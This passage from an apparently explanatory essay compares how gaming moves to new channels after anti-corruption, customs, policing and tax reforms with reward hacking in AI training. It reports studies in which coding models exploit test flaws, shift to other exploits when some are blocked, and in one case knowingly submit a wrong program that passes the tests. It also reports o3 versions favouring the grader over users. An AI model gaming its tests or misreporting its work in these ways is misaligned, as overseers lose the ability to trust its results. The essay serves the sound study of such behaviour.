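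A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trick works in only one training environment, while general reward-seeking works in all of them. At the start, the trick is 1,000 times as common as general reward-seeking. The model's tendency to use a strategy, called its weight, grows by 1% each time a training batch rewards it. The developer can run up to 1,000 batches.

| Training | Weight of the trick | Weight of reward-seeking |
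|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 batches in one environment | 21 million | 21,000 |
| 100 batches in each of ten environments | 2,700 | 21,000 |

With one environment, both strategies grow at the same rate and the trick stays far ahead. With ten environments, the trick earns a reward in only a tenth of the batches, and reward-seeking overtakes it. Real training is more complicated, because a strategy's advantage shrinks as it becomes common and a general strategy may work less well than a specialised one. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a more careful toy model, also concludes that reward-seeking can start out rarer and still win if training is varied enough.

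If this is right, it affects how well blocking an exploit works. Fixing a flaw takes away the advantage of a model that has learned one trick, but a model that looks for whatever the scorer rewards would start looking for another flaw, including in tasks it had never seen.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test in which a model learns from made-up documents that its grader wants one thing and someone else, such as its users, wants another. In tests of versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

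The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle whether the variety of training environments matters. Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one in a single environment and the other in many. They could then block every exploit that either copy had learned and compare how soon each began using a new one.

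## Predicting where gaming will move

A government can't run that kind of experiment on a customs office, so it has to use what happened after other reforms to predict where gaming will move. The table compares the main cases and gives rough displacement rates in brackets where the data allow.

| Case | Channel closed | Who had gained from it | Where gaming went | Evidence of a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
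| Indian road tenders | Blocking rivals or reading their bids | Favoured local contractors | No move detected | Limited; no data on bribes or disqualifications |
| World Bank loans | Uncompetitive open tenders | Buyers and favoured suppliers | Direct awards and other closed procedures (0.35 to 0.53) | Moderate; single bids stand in for harm |
| Chilean audits | Careless or improper auctions | Officers who cut corners | Direct contracts, often as "emergencies" | Strong on direction, weak on size |
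| Ukraine's Prozorro | Picking winners by hand | Favoured suppliers | Draft contracts, perhaps direct awards | Weak; war and new laws intervened |
| South Korean tenders | Leaking the reference price | Officials and favoured firms | Several bids from one owner | Weak; no figures from before |
| Madhya Pradesh tenders | Tampering with paper bids | Officials and favoured firms | The tender database (alleged) | Weak; all six defendants acquitted |
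| Madagascar customs | Steering declarations to chosen inspectors | Brokers, inspectors and probably IT staff | Switched-off notices (0.3 to 1.2) | Strong on the move, weaker on revenue |
| Philippine customs | Small shipments | Importers | Export processing zones (about 1.5) | Strong on the move, very imprecise on size |
| Countries joining the WTO | False prices | Importers and customs officers | False quantities and labels (about 1) | Fairly strong |
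| Mexico City smog checks | Tampering with engines | Car owners | Readings from a clean car | Weak on timing |
| Driving tests in Indian Punjab | Favours from examiners | Applicants, agents and examiners | Stand-in drivers, old footage (alleged) | Weak; arrests, not convictions |
| AI coding model | Two of three exploits | No person; hacks earned reward | The third exploit (0.6 to 0.9) | Strong, for one model and one kind of task |

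The rates run from about a third to well over 1, but they probably come from a biased sample. A finding that gaming moved makes a more surprising paper than a finding that it stopped, and data on the new channel tend to exist only where somebody already suspected a move.

The places gaming moved to have more in common than the rates at which it moved. Gaming mostly moved to a route that already existed, that the same people could use, and that inspectors watched less closely. Chile's officers, for example, already knew how to award a direct contract. The clearest exception is Madagascar, where IT staff had to invent the new route.

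### What a channel is worth

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Suppose an official can steer an ambulance contract in three ways but needs only one of them. Each channel is worth:

worth = gain − cost − (chance of detection × penalty)

The official uses the channel that is worth the most, or buys honestly if none is worth more than zero. The amounts in the table are invented and are in thousands of dollars. The penalty is 200, and the public loses an amount equal to the gain.

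| Channel | Gain | Cost | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scoring | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 70 |
| Direct award | 60 | 10 | 15% | 30 | 20 |
| Tailored specification | 100 | 60 | 25% | 50 | −10 |

The official starts with biased scoring. If an electronic auction makes that impossible, the official's best remaining option is a direct award. The public's loss falls from 100 to 60, so the reform only partly reduces gaming, with a displacement rate of 0.6.

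If auditors also start checking direct awards, and this raises the chance of detection from 15% to 30%, a direct award is then worth 60 − 10 − 60, or −10. None of the remaining channels is profitable, so gaming stops and the rate is 0.

Suppose instead that the auditors do nothing new, but a manufacturer supplies a ready-made specification, which cuts the cost of tailoring from 60 to 20. Tailoring is then worth 30, more than a direct award, and the public loses 100 as before. The reform leaves the official with 30 instead of 70 but does not reduce gaming. Closing the best channel always hurts the person using it, but the public benefits only if the next-best channel does less damage. If the replacement does more damage, the rate exceeds 1, as it may have in the Philippines.

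Real officials differ in their costs, their stakes and their fear of getting caught, so after most reforms some will switch and some will give up. The model predicts more switching where more is at stake, which matches the pattern in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*

The example also assumes that the channels are substitutes, but some work together. A firm might win a contract through biased scoring and then pad it with a friendly official's help. Closing the first channel would also reduce the padding, because a firm that no longer wins has no contract to pad. The displacement rate would then be negative.

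### Effort moves towards what is measured

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. Their explanation depends on workers having several tasks, some of which employers can't measure.

In a simple version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task, m, and an unmeasured one, u, to get the most from:

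bonus × m − strain of (m + u)

In the model, strain depends on total effort, so an hour spent on the unmeasured task is tiring and earns nothing. Any bonus therefore leads people to put all their effort into the measured task. A teacher whose pay depended on test scores would drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. The model also assumes that people don't mind a moderate amount of work, so a teacher on a fixed salary would still do some and would have no reason to neglect either task. A fixed wage can then be the better contract, even though it means not using a useful measure to set pay.

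Penalties can push effort away from the activity they target. In Chile, closer auditing of auctions led officers to use more direct contracts. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, an auditor should worry about the difference in scrutiny between the two procedures as well as the total. Extra checks on auctions would widen that difference.

### How often policing displaces crime

Criminologists have tested for decades whether blocking a crime in one place moves it elsewhere, an effect called displacement, and have mostly found that it does not. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, summarises a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as tighter security at cash machines. The evaluations contained 572 checks for side effects. Of these, 26% found signs of displacement, and 27% found the opposite,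 called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where the measure did not apply.

| What might change | Number of checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where a crackdown ends and stay away from a wider area than the police are watching.

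Reviews of policing reach similar conclusions. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024) covered 30 tests of whether crime moved when police dealt with problems such as public drinking and derelict buildings. Three tests found only displacement, 14 found only diffusion, three found both and ten found neither. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing in small high-crime areas and also found diffusion more likely than displacement. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and concluded that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas.

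By contrast, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a large randomised experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, in which more policing and better city services had modest effects on the chosen streets, and in most cases crime seemed to move to neighbouring ones. Property crime moved most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. In an earlier version (2019), the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2% to 3%, though they found suggestive evidence that murders and rapes fell by 5% across the city. They suggest that crimes with a lasting motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

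The 26% is how often reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains, not how much crime moved. Where studies had enough data to compare the two, less crime tended to move to other places than was prevented. But some displacement is invisible, for example when offenders switch to fraud that nobody reports.

Street crime is also an imperfect guide to procurement and customs, where officials and bidders usually change their method. Evaluators checked for a change of method only 49 times, while almost half of their checks were for crime moving to another place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three things that make displacement more likely: a strong motive, familiarity with the alternatives, and other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter may have none of these, but a customs broker who files declarations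 every week and saves money on each one has all three.

The policing studies are a good reason not to assume that displacement is total. But for people who game a process regularly and for money, a displacement rate of about half seems a more reasonable starting guess than zero. That guess rests on only a few cases, which probably overstate how often gaming moves.

### A short forecasting procedure

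The model and the cases suggest four steps:

1. Check that the reform really closes the channel, and identify who gained from it. If those people have lost their influence over the decision, expect little displacement.
2. List the other ways they could get the same gain. Include exemptions, the steps before and after the automated one, and control of the software.
3. Estimate what each route is worth, separately for people with a lot at stake and people with little. Where there are no figures, favour a route that already exists, that the same people know, and that inspectors rarely check.
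4. Start with a displacement rate of a half. Raise it if the best remaining route offers a similar gain at little extra cost or risk, and lower it if that route needs new skills or partners. Before the reform begins, start measuring the likeliest routes and one total, such as the price paid for standard goods.

The procedure correctly predicts where gaming moved among the World Bank's borrowers (to closed procedures), in Chile (to direct contracts) and in countries joining the WTO (to quantities and labels). These successes are weak evidence for the procedure, because the same cases suggested its steps. Its prediction for the Philippines is correct only because step 3 separates large players from small ones, an idea taken from the Philippine study. Without that distinction, the obvious forecast would have been that importers would split their shipments into even smaller parcels.

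The wrong predictions are more useful. In Madagascar, step 3 would have pointed to brokers bribing whichever inspector the draw selected, since brokers and inspectors already knew each other. Some brokers may have done that, but the gaming that researchers could measure was switching off notices. Step 2 would at least have put the IT staff on the list of people to watch.

For Indian roads, the procedure would have predicted more cost overruns or more unfair disqualifications. There is no estimate for disqualifications, but final payments did not detectably rise, so on the available evidence the prediction was wrong.

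In South Korea, the random price floor itself gave bidders a reason to enter several firms in one tender. A list of existing routes for gaming would not have included this one, so step 2 should also cover what the new rule will reward.

Anyone using the procedure would have misjudged the experiment in Pakistan's Punjab too. They would have expected more kickbacks, but prices fell. A government needs more than a forecast of gaming to judge whether a reform is worthwhile.

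Corporate tax in Ecuador is a somewhat fairer test, because the steps were not based on it. The tax authority used third-party information to find firms that had understated their revenue, and notified them. The firms still wanted to pay less tax, and they could claim higher costs on the same return, which the authority would find harder to verify. The procedure would therefore predict inflated costs and a high displacement rate. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* that firms reported 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue, a displacement rate of about 0.96.

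Even here the forecast would have had an important gap, because most firms did not respond to the notice, as Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) report in the published version of the study. The reform had not closed off anything those firms were doing, so they had no reason to switch methods. Anyone applying step 1 should ask what happens to people who ignore the new rule.

### Applying it to a coding model

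Beigi and colleagues tightened the tests for some copies of their coding model, blocking either two or all three of the known exploits.

When they blocked two of the three known exploits, it was easy to predict that hacking would move to the third at a high rate. The reward still favoured any program that passed, and the third exploit was familiar and still worked. Hacking did move there, and that exploit made up 85% to 91% of all hacks in each copy. The other hacks, roughly 5% to 11% of answers, probably passed in some other way, which would mean that the tests had flaws beyond the known three.

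When Beigi and colleagues blocked all three exploits, the procedure predicts that the model would move to hardcoding the expected answers. Some of the models that Hu and colleagues trained did this even on stricter tests. The displacement rate should be lower, because hardcoding works only if the model can work out or guess what the tests expect. Beigi and colleagues do not report how often the model hacked with all three exploits blocked, so the forecast is untested. Blocking only one exploit would test the procedure better, because it would then have to predict which of the other two would take over.

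Unlike a customs chief, developers can also measure how well the model understands the exploits before it uses them much. Beigi and colleagues' probe score improved predictions of later hacking compared with using current behaviour alone. Versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high probe score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for versions that had a low score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time.

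Reading the model's reasoning is less reliable. About a third of the understanding of exploits that the model showed when asked directly was missing from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. A model may also fail to identify a loophole in its own plan. Liu and colleagues asked their model to review the loopholes it had found in simulated regulations, and it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. The probe score doesn't always predict hacking either. One version of Llama 3 had the highest score of the small models tested, at 0.82, but hacked less than others with lower scores.

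### Where the comparison with institutions fails

Officials can think of a new scheme, compare it with the old one and switch before a reform begins. For example, many Ukrainian buyers signed contracts just before Prozorro became compulsory. Training, by contrast, can reinforce only behavior the model produces.

Suppose one exploit appears in one of every 100 programs a model writes, and a second, equally effective one appears in one of every 100,000. An official who knew of both would compare their benefits. A training run that produces 1,000 programs per training step will reward the common exploit about ten times per step and the rare one about once every 100 steps. For a model in training, step 3 should therefore rank exploits first by how often the model already produces them. After a patch, hacking may stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once the model happens to produce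 another exploit that works.

Punishment also works differently on models. Chile's officers, including some who had probably never been reprimanded, changed their behaviour because they feared a reprimand. In training, a penalty has no effect until the model tries an exploit and the scorer detects it. An exploit the scorer misses earns its full reward, so penalties can also steer training towards exploits that are harder to detect. This may partly explain why much larger penalties did little to reduce the number of loopholes found in Liu and colleagues' simulations.

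Diffusion of benefits is also harder to imagine in training. A burglar may hear about a crackdown and overestimate its reach, but Beigi and colleagues' model was given no information that its tests had changed.

These differences shrink as models get better at reasoning about their tests. At step 40, Beigi and colleagues' model treated 82% of a fixed set of hacked programs as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program was wrong. In one example it wrote that its answer did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, and submitted it anyway. A model that can reason like this might work out a new exploit within a single attempt, which is closer to what a scheming official does.

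The channel-choice model assumes that people's motives stay the same, but training also changes the coding model itself. As its probe score rose, the coding model gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. The score accounted for 77% of the variation in such answers between versions. Both rose during training, so the link may not be causal, although the probe score started to rise about 45 steps earlier. If learning to exploit tests makes a model behave worse elsewhere, a displacement rate that counts only hacked programs will understate the harm.
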